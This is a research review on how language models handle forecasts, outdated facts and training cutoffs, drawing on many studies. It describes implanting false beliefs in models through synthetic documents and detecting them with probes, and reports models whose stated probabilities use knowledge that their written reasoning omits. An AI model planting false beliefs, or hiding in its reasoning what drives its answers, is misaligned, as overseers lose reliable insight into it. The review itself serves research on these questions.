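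The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and sort statements into true and false. For the strictest version of this test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model. The probes recognised most of the implausible falsehoods, such as a new law of gravity, but missed every false claim about events after the cutoff and three of the five about recent events before it. This is probably because no earlier training text contradicts a claim about a later event. On most measures, the probability the model assigned to a false claim beforehand explained about 60% of the variation in how well it was implanted. Forecasts are usually about later events, and forecasters try to make them plausible, so they have both properties that made claims easy to implant.

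Two differences limit the comparison. The synthetic documents presented the events as having happened, without words like "expected" or "planned". The amount of text was also large, since a model typically began to treat a claim as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. There are easily that many pages about a famous telescope, but not about a local museum. The threshold may also be quite different when the pages are scattered among trillions of tokens on other subjects.

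The way training data frames a claim can affect a model in ways that direct questions don't reveal. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares training a model on instructions to assert a false claim with training it on descriptions of a world in which the claim is true. Both taught the model to state the claim. The descriptions appeared to change the model's beliefs more deeply, while the model trained on instructions contradicted the claim in its other behaviour. By analogy, a model trained on forecasts might give the same answer as one trained on false reports but abandon it more easily under questioning.

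Models may also learn to hedge merely as a habit of style. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), small models trained on English web text used expressions such as "perhaps" and "not sure" in roughly 4% of their outputs, whether or not the question resembled their training data. Models trained on Japanese Wikipedia almost never hedged. A model trained on Classical Chinese hedged more on familiar material (8.3%) than on unfamiliar material (3.5%), the opposite of what a reader would want. These models were trained only to predict text. Fine-tuned assistants do better, as their refusals to answer questions about recent news show, but that caution comes from the fine-tuning, not from the hedges in old forecasts.

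### Learning which sources to believe

A model could also discount forecasts by learning which kinds of text turn out to be right. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) showed in *Taken out of context* that this is possible on a small scale. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots, each described differently by two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included an unattributed description that matched one outlet's version. The other 20 served as the test. When TechNews was right about all 40, the model gave TechNews's version for 98% of the test chatbots. That share was 100% when TechNews was right 90% of the time, 92% when it was right 75% of the time, and 60% when the two outlets were right equally often. The model only had to repeat the descriptions, and early attempts to make it act on them were inconclusive.

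In work that first appeared the same year, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the outlets with meaningless strings of letters, so that the model could not rely on any earlier idea of what a good source looks like. Sentences with one string gave correct identities for invented names, and sentences with the other gave wrong ones. Questions and answers elsewhere in the data showed which identities were correct. The researchers then trained the model on sentences about new names, some with each string, but included no questions about those names. The model later answered questions about the new names better if their sentences had carried the reliable string. The earlier training had changed how much the model learned from each kind of sentence, an effect the researchers call implicit meta-learning.

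The effect was small and fragile. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters, and it disappeared when the famous person's name came before the invented one. In one variant the reliable string was right 95% of the time, and the model followed it even where the questions and answers contradicted it, so a source's good record could outweigh direct evidence that it was wrong in a particular case.

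The cause of such results is uncertain. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains them as the model inferring from its training data that a source is reliable. Measurements by Krasheninnikov and colleagues partly support a more mechanical explanation they consider, in which training moves the parameters to a point where learning a sentence from the reliable source also improves the answers to related questions.

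Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, gave a model conflicting biographies of 1,000 fictional people. The model preferred newspaper style to novel style in 63.9% of comparisons, and correct spelling to poor spelling in 59.5%. The researchers suspected that models favour features found in texts that usually agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they began each biography with "According to Global News" and a volume number, which stood in for publication time. For some people, they added texts that agreed with the low-numbered volumes more often than with the high-numbered ones. The model then preferred the low-numbered volumes for other people too, although nothing else in the data favoured either version.

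This shows that a model can learn to prefer texts from a particular period, but it prefers the period whose texts agree with the most other texts. In the example of the transport minister, 900 of the 1,000 pages come from before the handover, so a model would learn to prefer the older pages. Such a preference can be reversed, as the model's preference for newspapers was when Li and colleagues made the novels agree with nine times as many other texts as the newspapers did.

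Slocum and colleagues found that the credibility of sources had almost no effect. They rewrote their synthetic documents to cite real institutions, invented ones or none at all, and models learned the false claims equally well from each version. One plausible explanation is that their documents all agreed, whereas the other experiments had two sources that contradicted each other. An undisputed forecast resembles the case where all the documents agree, because no page contradicts it until someone revises the forecast or reports the outcome.

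A model that can identify a poor source won't necessarily discount it, even when the source is in the prompt. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found that models could identify the better sources. But when given a single untrustworthy document and told to ignore such sources, every model still used it more than 35% of the time. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a similar failure with multiple-choice questions. Two models moved towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt put the predictor's accuracy at 25% (chance level) or 0%.

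### From marked falsehoods to forecasts

The experiments on sources suggest that a model needs outcomes to learn how reliable forecasts are. Berglund and colleagues supplied an independent description of two thirds of their chatbots. The only equivalent for forecasts is follow-up reports, which cover successes more often than failures. With the assumed numbers above, 93% of the announcements with a reported outcome would look correct, although organisations completed only 60% of the projects. In the chatbot experiment, 90% reliability was enough for the model to follow a source every time.

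A model can learn to reject whatever follows a warning that a text is false, because the warning stays valid forever. It can't apply the same rule to the word "will", because many forecasts come true. The correct interpretation depends on the date. Before 2018, "will launch in 2018" describes a plan, and afterwards it leaves open whether the launch took place. To interpret the sentence correctly, a model needs to know when the sentence was written and what the date is now, which is one reason to put dates on training text.

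A model may retain a claim's verb tense better than a warning about the claim, because the tense is part of the verb, while a warning can be at the top of the page, far from the claim. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that OLMo2's choice of tense after a given year closely follows its training data, which suggests that models do learn tense. But the finding concerns years in general, and a model could use the right tense after "in 2018" and still be wrong about what happened to a particular telescope.

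Whether a forecast appears in the prompt or in the training data also matters. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a model treat any fact in a tag as its own knowledge by fine-tuning it on documents that each followed a tag containing a false fact. On simple questions about facts it had not seen in training, the model did so 65% of the time after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000, compared with 9% for the original model. Facts about events after the cutoff were the exception in every other test, because the model tended to name the prompt as their source. A separate model trained on documents about each fact was more likely to present these facts as its own knowledge. A retrieved forecast may therefore keep its attribution, while the same forecast in the training data can lose it.

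An experiment on forecasts would not be difficult. Researchers could invent several hundred events, describe each as planned, as predicted by a named person or as completed, and fine-tune copies of one model on the different versions. They could add outcome reports for only some of the events. They could then ask questions set before and after each planned date to test whether the model had kept the qualifier "planned" or "predicted". Questions that depend on an event without mentioning it would show whether the qualifier affected more than the model's direct answers about the event.

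## Whether models confuse what was expected with what happened

A model can learn both a forecast and its outcome and still report the forecast as what happened. To measure how often this occurs, researchers would need events that turned out differently from what people expected, such as a postponed launch or an election that the favourite lost. They would then ask models what happened and count how often the answer is the expected result. No one seems to have published such a test, whether with prediction-market questions, planned launches or scheduled events. Several experiments come close, although they mainly test how well models forecast or recall statistics.

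### Resolved forecasting questions

The closest experiment is in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), where Li, Wang and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly 475 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. About 200 of the questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest had resolved after the latest. The models could therefore have read the outcomes of only the earlier questions during training.

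The researchers scored each answer with the Brier score,

B = (p − y)²,

where p is the probability the model gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The models averaged 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Early human forecasts on Metaculus scored 0.232 and 0.243, so the later questions were hardly more difficult. A comparison between two models points the same way. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data runs to about the end of 2024 and covers most questions that resolved in the last quarter of that year, while GPT-5.1's ends in September 2024 and covers none of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 on these questions and GPT-5.1 only 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model could have read about.

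Models therefore do use outcomes they have read. But 0.11 is some way from the zero a model would score if it knew every outcome and said so. A model would score 0.11 by giving the right answer a probability of 67% every time, or by being certain every time and wrong on 11% of the questions. The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap. "Will Russia and Ukraine have a lasting ceasefire by Jan 1, 2024?" presents a settled matter as open, which invites a hedged answer. Some outcomes may also have received too little coverage for the models to learn them.

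The scores do not show whether the models' errors followed old expectations. Li and colleagues could check this using the early human forecasts they collected. On questions where most forecasters expected the wrong result, a model that repeats expectations would agree with the forecasters, unlike one that has learned the outcome.

In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) ran a larger test, using language models to turn news articles from 2020 to 2024 into 31,510 questions. One asked whether a committee of the US House of Representatives would vote unanimously for a bill that could ban TikTok. Each question was worded as if the event had not yet happened, and the article supplied the answer. Between January 2020 and December 2024, accuracy fell by an average of 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice questions. The decline was gradual and began before the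 models' cutoffs, which fits the thin coverage of a corpus's final months. Access to recent articles could raise accuracy but did not stop the decline. These results are weaker evidence about forecasts than the Metaculus results, because nobody recorded what people expected before each article appeared.

### Scheduled events

Government agencies publish economic statistics on a fairly regular schedule. In *Total Recall?*, a study from the US Federal Reserve, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) used this schedule to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a June 2024 model with an April 2024 training cutoff, without web access. For each day in a 60-week period from 1 January 2014, they told the model to assume it was 5 p.m. that day and asked for the latest month for which an agency had published a given statistic. They asked this ten times for each date and each of 13 monthly indicators, including consumer prices,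 retail sales and housing starts.

The model was usually roughly right about when each publication was due but was sometimes off by a few days. On 20.2% of days there was at least one indicator for which more than half of the answers named a month whose figures were not yet out. Each indicator had this problem on fewer than 7% of days, but the affected days differed between indicators. In early January 2015, for example, the model confidently answered that the unemployment rate for December was already out. This matched the usual schedule, in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the rate on the first Friday of the month, which was 2 January, but that month it published the rate on the 9th.

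The opposite error, naming old figures when newer ones were available, was more common. In some answers the model wrote that it was being conservative and would name a month only if it was very sure. The researchers then told it to name the newer month whenever it was at least 51% sure. It became more accurate on construction spending but less accurate on consumer prices, where it now too often named a month before that month's figures were available. The new prompt shifted the model's guesses toward newer months, but the model still lacked the exact dates.

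van Adrichem and colleagues tested better-known events, including some that had not yet taken place. They gave OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B 29 sentence openings, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", and compared the probability of "was" or "were" as the next word with that of "is", "are" or "will". The events ranged from 2010 to 2028, and the models' training data ends in December 2023. The past tense dominated throughout, even for the 2026 football World Cup and the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. In the fine-tuned versions of the models it dominated even more.

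The models continued sentences about future events as if the events were over, which is the opposite of treating a settled question as open. But this does not show that they mistook a plan for a fact. Sentences that begin with "During the" and a named event usually describe the past, so the models may have followed that pattern without using the event's date. When the opening contains a year instead of an event, the same models do change tense near the end of their training data. The evidence is also thin, because only seven of the 29 events came after the cutoff, and one of those, the presidential election that Donald Trump won in 2024, is worded identically to the item for 2016.

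The same models can also give outdated answers instead of premature ones. In a separate test, van Adrichem and colleagues asked them for the most recent holder of an office or title, or the most recent host of a sporting event. The versions without fine-tuning gave a real but outdated answer 81% of the time and the current one 4% of the time. The form of the question seems to affect which kind of error a model makes.

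### First estimates and revised figures

Crane and colleagues also tested how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recall the statistics themselves. The US government publishes a first estimate of each quarter's economic growth soon after the quarter ends, then revises it as more data arrives; each published version is called a vintage. Like a forecast, the first estimate leaves the training data with both an early and a later answer to the same question. An undated sentence about growth in a given quarter could refer to either, and newspapers report first estimates far more often than revisions.

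The researchers asked the model for the values of four statistics in every quarter from the 1940s onwards, ten times per quarter, and averaged the answers. It recalled some statistics much better than others. For the 2010s, its typical error (the root mean square) was 0.07 percentage points for the unemployment rate and 0.15 for inflation, but 1.07 for growth in gross domestic product (GDP) and 2.60 for growth in industrial production. It reproduced recessions and recoveries in GDP but missed many quarter-to-quarter swings.

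To see which vintage the model was recalling, the researchers asked once for revised GDP growth and once for the first estimate. For the years 1980 to 2019, they then looked for the weighted average of the two published figures that best matched the model's answers:

answer ≈ w × first estimate + (1 − w) × revised figure.

| What the prompt asked for | Weight on the first estimate | Weight on the revised figure |
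|---|---|---|
| Revised figure | 0.408 | 0.592 |
| First estimate | 0.656 | 0.344 |

The requested vintage had the larger weight in both cases, so the model did respond to the question. But the other vintage still accounted for between a third and two fifths of the answer. Suppose that the first estimate for some quarter was 2.0% and the revised figure is 3.0% (invented numbers). A request for the revised figure would then produce, on average,

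0.408 × 2.0 + 0.592 × 3.0 = 2.592,

or about 2.6%. A request for the first estimate would produce 0.656 × 2.0 + 0.344 × 3.0 = 2.344, or about 2.3%. The government never published either number.

An average of 2.6% could mean that the model answered 2.6%, or that it answered 2.0% in four of the ten runs and 3.0% in the other six. The regression cannot distinguish these cases because the researchers averaged the ten runs first. Answers to the same GDP question had a standard deviation of almost 0.8 percentage points, so either is possible. The difference matters for other kinds of fact. A model can't blend a museum's planned and actual opening years into a year in between, but it could give the planned year in some conversations and the actual year in others.

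The weights also describe the whole period better than they describe any single quarter. Even the best weighted average missed the model's answers by about 1.4 percentage points, which is more than the size of many revisions. Other errors, such as smoothing over sharp swings, therefore matter at least as much as mixing vintages.

For most of the four statistics, the model's errors, measured over the previous six quarters, roughly doubled in the last year before the April 2024 cutoff. Crane and colleagues suggest thin coverage of the final months as a possible cause.

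The researchers also asked for values up to early 2027, almost three years after the cutoff. The model's answers followed a smooth path from the last values in its training data and missed the weak GDP growth of early 2025, as anyone's estimate from April 2024 probably would have. The model's explanations described these numbers as forecasts. But the researchers used a second language model to reduce each answer to a single number, and in that form an estimate for 2026 looks just like a recalled statistic for 2016. A program that keeps only the number can therefore make a forecast look like a fact, even when the model has labelled it correctly.

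### Later knowledge in a simulated past

Information about an outcome can also affect what a model presents as an earlier expectation. Researchers often test forecasting on past events, because waiting for new ones takes too long, and tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. To do this, the model has to separate what people knew at the time from what happened later.

Li and colleagues told nine models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If this had worked, the models would have done no better on questions from before their cutoffs than on those from after. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% on business questions but 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the press covers elections and wars so heavily. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023. Its explanation was that the Turkish and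 Hungarian parliaments had given their approval, which they did only after the date in the instruction.

Most leaks were harder to spot. The researchers also asked the models to reason in writing before answering. Models trained specifically for reasoning kept forbidden information out of 98.8% of these texts, yet their remaining gap was 0.097 on the Brier scale, compared with 0.067 for the other models. A model's probability can therefore reflect an outcome that its written reasoning leaves out.

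In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) developed a check that does not require reading the model's reasoning. They gave a model the US interest rate, growth and inflation on a real date, such as 15 May 2005, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They then gave it the same three numbers but claimed the date was 15 February 2030. In both prompts, they told the model to use no knowledge of the world after 15 May 2002 except the three numbers. A model that complied would have the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should be about the same. They repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts per prompt.

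All three models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed. Their forecasts with the real date and with the 2030 date differed most around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. The figures for November 2008 were an interest rate of 1%, growth of 0.8% and inflation of 3.7%. With the real date, the models mostly interpreted these as the start of a recession. With the 2030 date, they gave more weight to the risk of inflation and forecast higher values for all three. The figures for May 2021 were similar (0%, 0.4% and 4.2%), but the models forecast higher growth with the real date than with the 2030 date, because they identified a recovery from the pandemic.

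These differences do not prove that the models knew the future. In the answers that the researchers read, most of the forbidden information concerned the three years before the forecast date, and only a few answers mentioned anything later. In one of those few, from a second version of the test that allowed knowledge up to the forecast date, Qwen3 Instruct justified an inflation forecast dated August 2008 by citing the "sharp drop in oil and commodity prices" that followed in late 2008 and early 2009. A model may also react to the date itself. Qwen3 Instruct's growth forecasts varied with the month, so comparing a date in August with one in February exaggerated the difference. A clear difference remained when Eliseev and Seleznev matched the months.

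Crane and colleagues found signs of a subtler leak. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the first estimate of GDP growth in quarter t and told it to use no data from later quarters. They then compared the model's error with the amount by which growth in the next quarter surprised professional forecasters:

error(t) = published growth(t) − model's answer(t),

surprise(t + 1) = published growth(t + 1) − growth that forecasters expected for t + 1.

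In any given quarter, nobody could have known how far the next quarter's growth would differ from forecasts, so this surprise should be unrelated to the error in the model's answer for the current quarter. The researchers found no relation when they considered the surprise alone, but they did find one after accounting for recent growth and the growth that forecasters expected. For 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, each percentage point of surprise growth in the next quarter was associated with an answer about 0.16 points higher for the current quarter. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because it assumes that the professional forecasters had used all the information available to them.

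In all these cases, knowing the outcome affected the model's simulated expectation. This suggests that models are unlikely to mistake old forecasts for the outcomes of heavily reported events. The risk should be greater for events with little follow-up coverage, such as quietly cancelled projects, but these tests mostly left such events out.

### Forecasts that barely move

An expectation can also become stale during a conversation, if the user supplies news and the model's estimate stays almost the same. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos studied this in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), using 1,613 pairs, each made up of a Metaculus question and a news item that appeared while the question was open. They asked six small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, for a probability before and after reading the news. They then compared the change in each model's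 forecast with the change in the combined human forecast over the same period.

The models changed their forecasts too little. Their forecasts moved in the same direction as the human ones (up, down or not at all) in only 22% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. When asked only which way the news should move the forecast, the best model agreed with people 49% of the time. Supplying all the earlier news as well made the two larger reasoning models less accurate on both tasks.

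The rating scale may explain part of the low agreement. The models rated likelihood from 1 to 10, but any movement in the human forecast counted as a change. If people moved from 62% to 63% and a model stayed at 6, this counted as a disagreement. The scale is not the whole explanation, because agreement was just as low when the researchers used the models' token probabilities and ignored changes below five percentage points. Larger models may respond to news much better than these six did. The news items were also mostly interim reports rather than final outcomes, so the study shows how models revise an expectation but not whether they replace it with a known result.

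### How to test it directly

The table ranks the evidence by how close it comes to the original question.

| Evidence, closest first | What a direct test would add |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, resolved questions | A count of errors that match what people had expected |
| Crane and colleagues, publication dates | Events that never took place, and questions about the present |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, event tense | Answers that state what happened, not just a verb |
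| Dai and colleagues, news questions | A record of expectations from before the event |
| Crane and colleagues, GDP vintages | Forecasts in place of first estimates |
| Eliseev and Seleznev, fake dates | Old forecasts that the model could repeat |
| Yuan and colleagues, response to news | Final outcomes |

A direct test would start with a list of dated expectations, such as launch schedules, election forecasts and product announcements, and a record of what happened. About half of the expectations should have come true, because a model that guesses that most events will not happen would do well on a list of failed plans without knowing any of the outcomes. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) found that models do tend to guess this way.

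The researchers would turn off web search and vary whether the outcome falls inside the model's training data and whether the prompt gives the current date. For a satellite that a space agency planned to launch in March 2026, the best answers would be as follows.

| | Prompt gives the current date, December 2026 | Prompt gives no date |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome in the training data | Report what happened | Report what happened |
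| Outcome after the training data | Say that the planned date has passed and the result is unknown | Give the plan and say when it was current |

With two models that have different cutoffs, the researchers could use the same events in both rows, as in the comparison of GPT-5.1 with DeepSeek-V3.2. An event from before a model's cutoff may still be missing from its training data, so at least one model should have public training data that the researchers can search for reports of the outcome. All the experiments in the ranking used models released in 2025 or earlier, so the test should also include current models.

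The questions need careful wording because they can imply an answer. "Will the satellite launch in March?" implies that the launch is still to come, and "When did the satellite launch?" implies that it took place. "What is the status of the satellite?" implies neither. The researchers would then sort the answers by whether they report the actual outcome, report the expected outcome as fact, describe the matter as still open, give a plan with its date, or decline to answer.

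Not every false report of success comes from an old forecast, because models sometimes simply guess. To separate the two, the researchers could add comparable events that nobody had announced or predicted and that did not happen. The effect of the forecasts would be

E = A − B,

where A is the share of failed expectations that the model reports as having come true, and B is the share of the unannounced events that it reports as having happened. Suppose there are 200 events of each kind, and the model wrongly reports 30 of the failed expectations and 10 of the unannounced events as real. Then E is 15% − 5% = 10 percentage points. The standard error is about 3 points, so a few hundred events would be enough to detect an effect of this size.

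Telling a model the current date should help if it learned the outcome of the launch in training but answers as if it were still an earlier year. If the outcome came after the training data ends, the date could make the answer worse. Without a date, the model might correctly say that, according to its latest information, the agency plans to launch the satellite in March 2026. Told that it is December 2026, the model might assume that the launch went ahead and report it as fact.

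## Which year a model's answers come from

A model with training data up to 2022 may still answer as if the year were 2019. Research on how models age began with a simpler measurement, how well they predict text written after their training data ends. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of models on equal amounts of text. One model in each pair learned only from documents up to September 2017, while the other's training data included documents from 2018 and 2019. Both then predicted other documents from those two years.

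The model with older data had higher perplexity than the one with newer data, by 6% on one news collection, 8% on abstracts of scientific papers and 16% on a larger news collection. The gap widened over the two years. Predictions of names and numbers worsened the most, and predictions worsened faster for text about politics and sport than for text about lifestyle. Larger models worsened in the same way, and a model with recent data could outperform one 60% larger that lacked it.

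These models had no data on the events in question, so their losses were mostly unavoidable. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) studied an avoidable kind of error. They asked which answer a model gives when its training data contains several, each correct for a different year.

### Scoring an answer against every year

Zhao and colleagues collected tables with a time column from the English Wikipedia of January 2024 and had GPT-4 turn them into questions, such as who most recently won the Stanley Cup. They kept 20,148 questions that each had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. The questions averaged 15.6 answers each, so these facts typically change every year or two. In a manual check of 200 questions, 185 were sound.

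The researchers compared each model answer with the correct answers for all 24 years. Their measure was F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the correct one, and R is the share of words in the correct answer that the model produced, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For example, the answer "Kishida" where "Fumio Kishida" is correct has P = 1 and R = 0.5, which gives 0.67.

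Suppose the target year is 2022 and a model names Yoshihide Suga as prime minister of Japan. Suga left office in October 2021, so the F1 for the target year is 0. The highest F1 for any year is 1, because the answer was once correct. Zhao and colleagues also used a decayed F1, which takes off a fifth for every year between the target and the year that the answer fits:

decayed F1 = max over all years i of [F1 for year i × 0.8^|i − 2022|].

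The answer "Suga" fits 2021 and gets 0.8. An answer last correct in 2019 would get 0.8³, or about half.

Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta with a September 2022 cutoff, scored highest against the answers for 2019. The researchers then tried three ways to move its answers to 2022.

The simplest method was a dated prompt, which added the year to the question and showed the model five other questions with their 2022 answers. They also fine-tuned the model on 5,000 undated questions with 2022 answers, choosing questions that the model could already sometimes answer correctly. In the adaptive version, they looked for the latest year for which the model could answer each question correctly, then trained it to state that year along with the answer.

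| Llama 2 70B | F1 for 2022 | Decayed F1 for 2022 | Highest F1 for any year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date | 17.2 | 34.1 | 55.9 |
| Dated prompt | 27.4 | 40.3 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning to 2022 | 27.9 | 40.7 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 40.0 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning to 2022 raised the model's F1 score for that year from 17.2 to 27.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, a relative gain of 62%. The score was still low, partly because the model's training data covered only the first part of 2022.

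### Newer answers that the model had but did not give

Fine-tuning seems to have raised the score by moving the model's answers from other years to 2022, rather than by teaching it new facts. The dated prompt raised the score almost as much, even though it leaves every parameter unchanged and contains no answers to the test questions. The highest F1 for any year also hardly changed, from 55.9 to 55.4, and it should have risen if the model had learned new facts.

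Zhao and colleagues found evidence against two other explanations for the gain. Memorisation is unlikely, because the test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions, and the gain was no larger for test questions that resembled the training ones. Practice with the question format doesn't explain the gain either, because fine-tuning on answers from random years did not move the model's answers towards the present.

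Fine-tuning on Natural Questions, an older collection of questions and answers, moved the model's answers towards 2017. The researchers suspect this is because much of the collection's information dates from around then. If so, fine-tuning a model on old questions can make its answers less current.

These results fit the example of the transport minister, since a date in the question can make a model rely more on the few newer pages. A model can also be made to give older answers. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 to answer as of 2010, its score for that year rose to 2.8 times the original. It adapted best to 2019, probably because the most recent years had too little coverage.

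*Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2025) describes a way to get the newer answers without examples or training. Asked for the current prime minister of Japan, the smallest Llama 2 model named Suga. The researchers then ran the text "2022" through the model, recorded its internal activity, and added a multiple of that to its activity for the question. The model now named Fumio Kishida, who was in office in 2022. Across their tests, the method improved scores by up to 44% compared with asking the question without a year, and by up to 16% compared with naming the year in the question.

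Govindan and colleagues also found weaknesses in Zhao and colleagues' questions. Some ask which edition of an awards ceremony was the most recent, which a model can work out by counting up from an older edition. Others have a year as the answer, and almost any year in this century gets an F1 of about 0.5. Zhao and colleagues had limited the problem by discarding 90% of the questions with numerical or very common answers. These questions therefore probably don't account for the 62%, but that figure is only a rough measure of how much unused knowledge the model had.

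### Newer models

In the closest test on a newer model, van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo2 for the latest holders of titles and offices and got mostly outdated answers. The implied year varied widely from one fact to the next, so any single year given for a model's answers is at best an average. Fine-tuned versions gave answers closer to the cutoff and were current more often, 25% of the time, but they declined to answer 54% of the questions.

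The 2025 benchmark evolveQA tests facts about cloud computing and health, using questions drawn from dated reports by Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the World Health Organization. According to *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), accuracy was 6% to 31% lower on facts that had changed. Models often chose the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when they had to write their own. This again suggests that they had the newer knowledge and did not use it. But multiple choice is also easier in other ways. For example, when the options are version numbers, a model can do well by picking the highest.

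Models do not always give the answer for the year named in the question. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, asked a Mistral model who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992. It correctly named Nawaz Sharif but gave the same name for 1970, 1995 and 2010. They also tested GPT-4 on 3,000 questions about news from 1987 to 2007. It answered 43.3% correctly with the year included and 23.0% with the year removed, so more than half of its correct answers did not depend on the date.

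Models can also give the current answer without correctly stating how long it has been true. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) scores eight models on up-to-date questions, first on the answer alone and then on both the answer and its dates. Requiring correct dates lowered performance on the Wikipedia questions by 21.7% on average.

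Studies of the internal workings of newer models have begun to show how a year in the question affects the answer. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) broke down the activity of three small models into features, which are patterns that each respond to a recognisable kind of text. In Gemma 2 2B, 31 features responded to any year in the prompt, others responded only to particular years, and one responded to language about the coronavirus pandemic. Reversing the 31 general features moved the model away from its answer for the named year and towards its answer for "most recent". Reversing 31 random features barely changed the balance between the two answers.

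### Medical guidelines

Medical advice changes more slowly than sports results, and an outdated answer can do more harm. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared successive versions of guidelines from the same organisation on the same subject and turned 721 differences into multiple-choice questions. Each question offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible wrong ones and "I don't know".

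| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Either wrong option | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% |

The remaining answers were invalid. GPT-5 chose the outdated option about ten times as often as each of the wrong options, so most of its errors were not random guesses. Llama 3.1 8B chose it less than four times as often. GPT-5, the stronger model, made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of its mistakes were advice that had once been correct.

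When a question asked for the recommendation of a named older guideline, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current advice. They favoured the newest version, whereas Llama 2 favoured older answers to Zhao and colleagues' questions. The difference may be due to how quickly the answers change. People have had years to cite a 2015 guideline that is still in force, but only a year to write about last year's winner of a championship.

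Accuracy also fell roughly in a straight line for newer guidelines, without a sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training data. Similarly, in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models scored highest on historical and timeless French trivia and lower on questions about the 2000s to 2020s. News events may show a clearer break. *TiEBe* (2025) reports a marked drop in accuracy for events from 2023 to 2025, the period in which the tested models' cutoffs fell, and most models also refused more questions. The comparison is rough because that benchmark groups two or three years together.

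Search tools did not reliably improve GPT-5's accuracy on current advice, which rose by 5.6 percentage points with one set of tools and fell by 3.2 with another. Guan and colleagues describe one failure in which the software retrieved the right guideline along with other documents that conflicted with it.

### Five kinds of answer about a football coach

An outdated answer can sound as confident as a correct one, so Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues looked for signs of outdated knowledge inside the model (*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, 2026). They used Wikidata, a public database that records when people took and left a post, to write 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts. The questions asked who headed a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year between 2010 and 2026.

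They call a fact drifted if the correct answer at a model's training cutoff differs from the one in their April 2026 copy of Wikidata. Combining this with the model's answer gives five main categories. The question of who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 can illustrate all of them. Thomas Tuchel coached the club until December 2020, Christophe Galtier from July 2022 to July 2023, and Luis Enrique after that.

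| Model's cutoff | Model's answer | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Luis Enrique | Stable-correct | The coach has not changed since the cutoff |
| June 2024 | Tuchel | Anachronism | The coach has not changed since the cutoff, but the model names an earlier one |
| September 2022 | Galtier | Obsolete-current | Galtier was the coach at the cutoff |
| September 2022 | Tuchel | Stale-recall | The coach has changed since the cutoff, and Tuchel had left before it |
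| September 2022 | Someone who never coached the club | Confabulation | The answer matches no coach on record |

Llama 2 gave Tuchel as its answer, but he had left the club almost two years before the model's training data ended, so the training cutoff alone doesn't explain the error.

This was common in all six models that Elbadry and colleagues tested, which have training cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. Across the six models, the counts for drifted facts add up to 850 outdated answers. Of these, 454 (53%) were already wrong at the cutoff because they named someone who had left office by then, and the other 396 named the person in office at the cutoff.

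Confabulations were far more common, at 2,139. The models were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and many of the questions were obscure. Some of the answers counted as confabulations may be real names that the matching software failed to recognise.

### Finding drifted facts from inside a model

To detect drift, Elbadry and colleagues used a linear probe on the model's internal activity. If h is the list of numbers describing that activity at the start of the model's answer, the probe computes

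score = w · h + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. A positive score predicts that the fact has changed since the cutoff. The researchers trained a probe for each model on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest.

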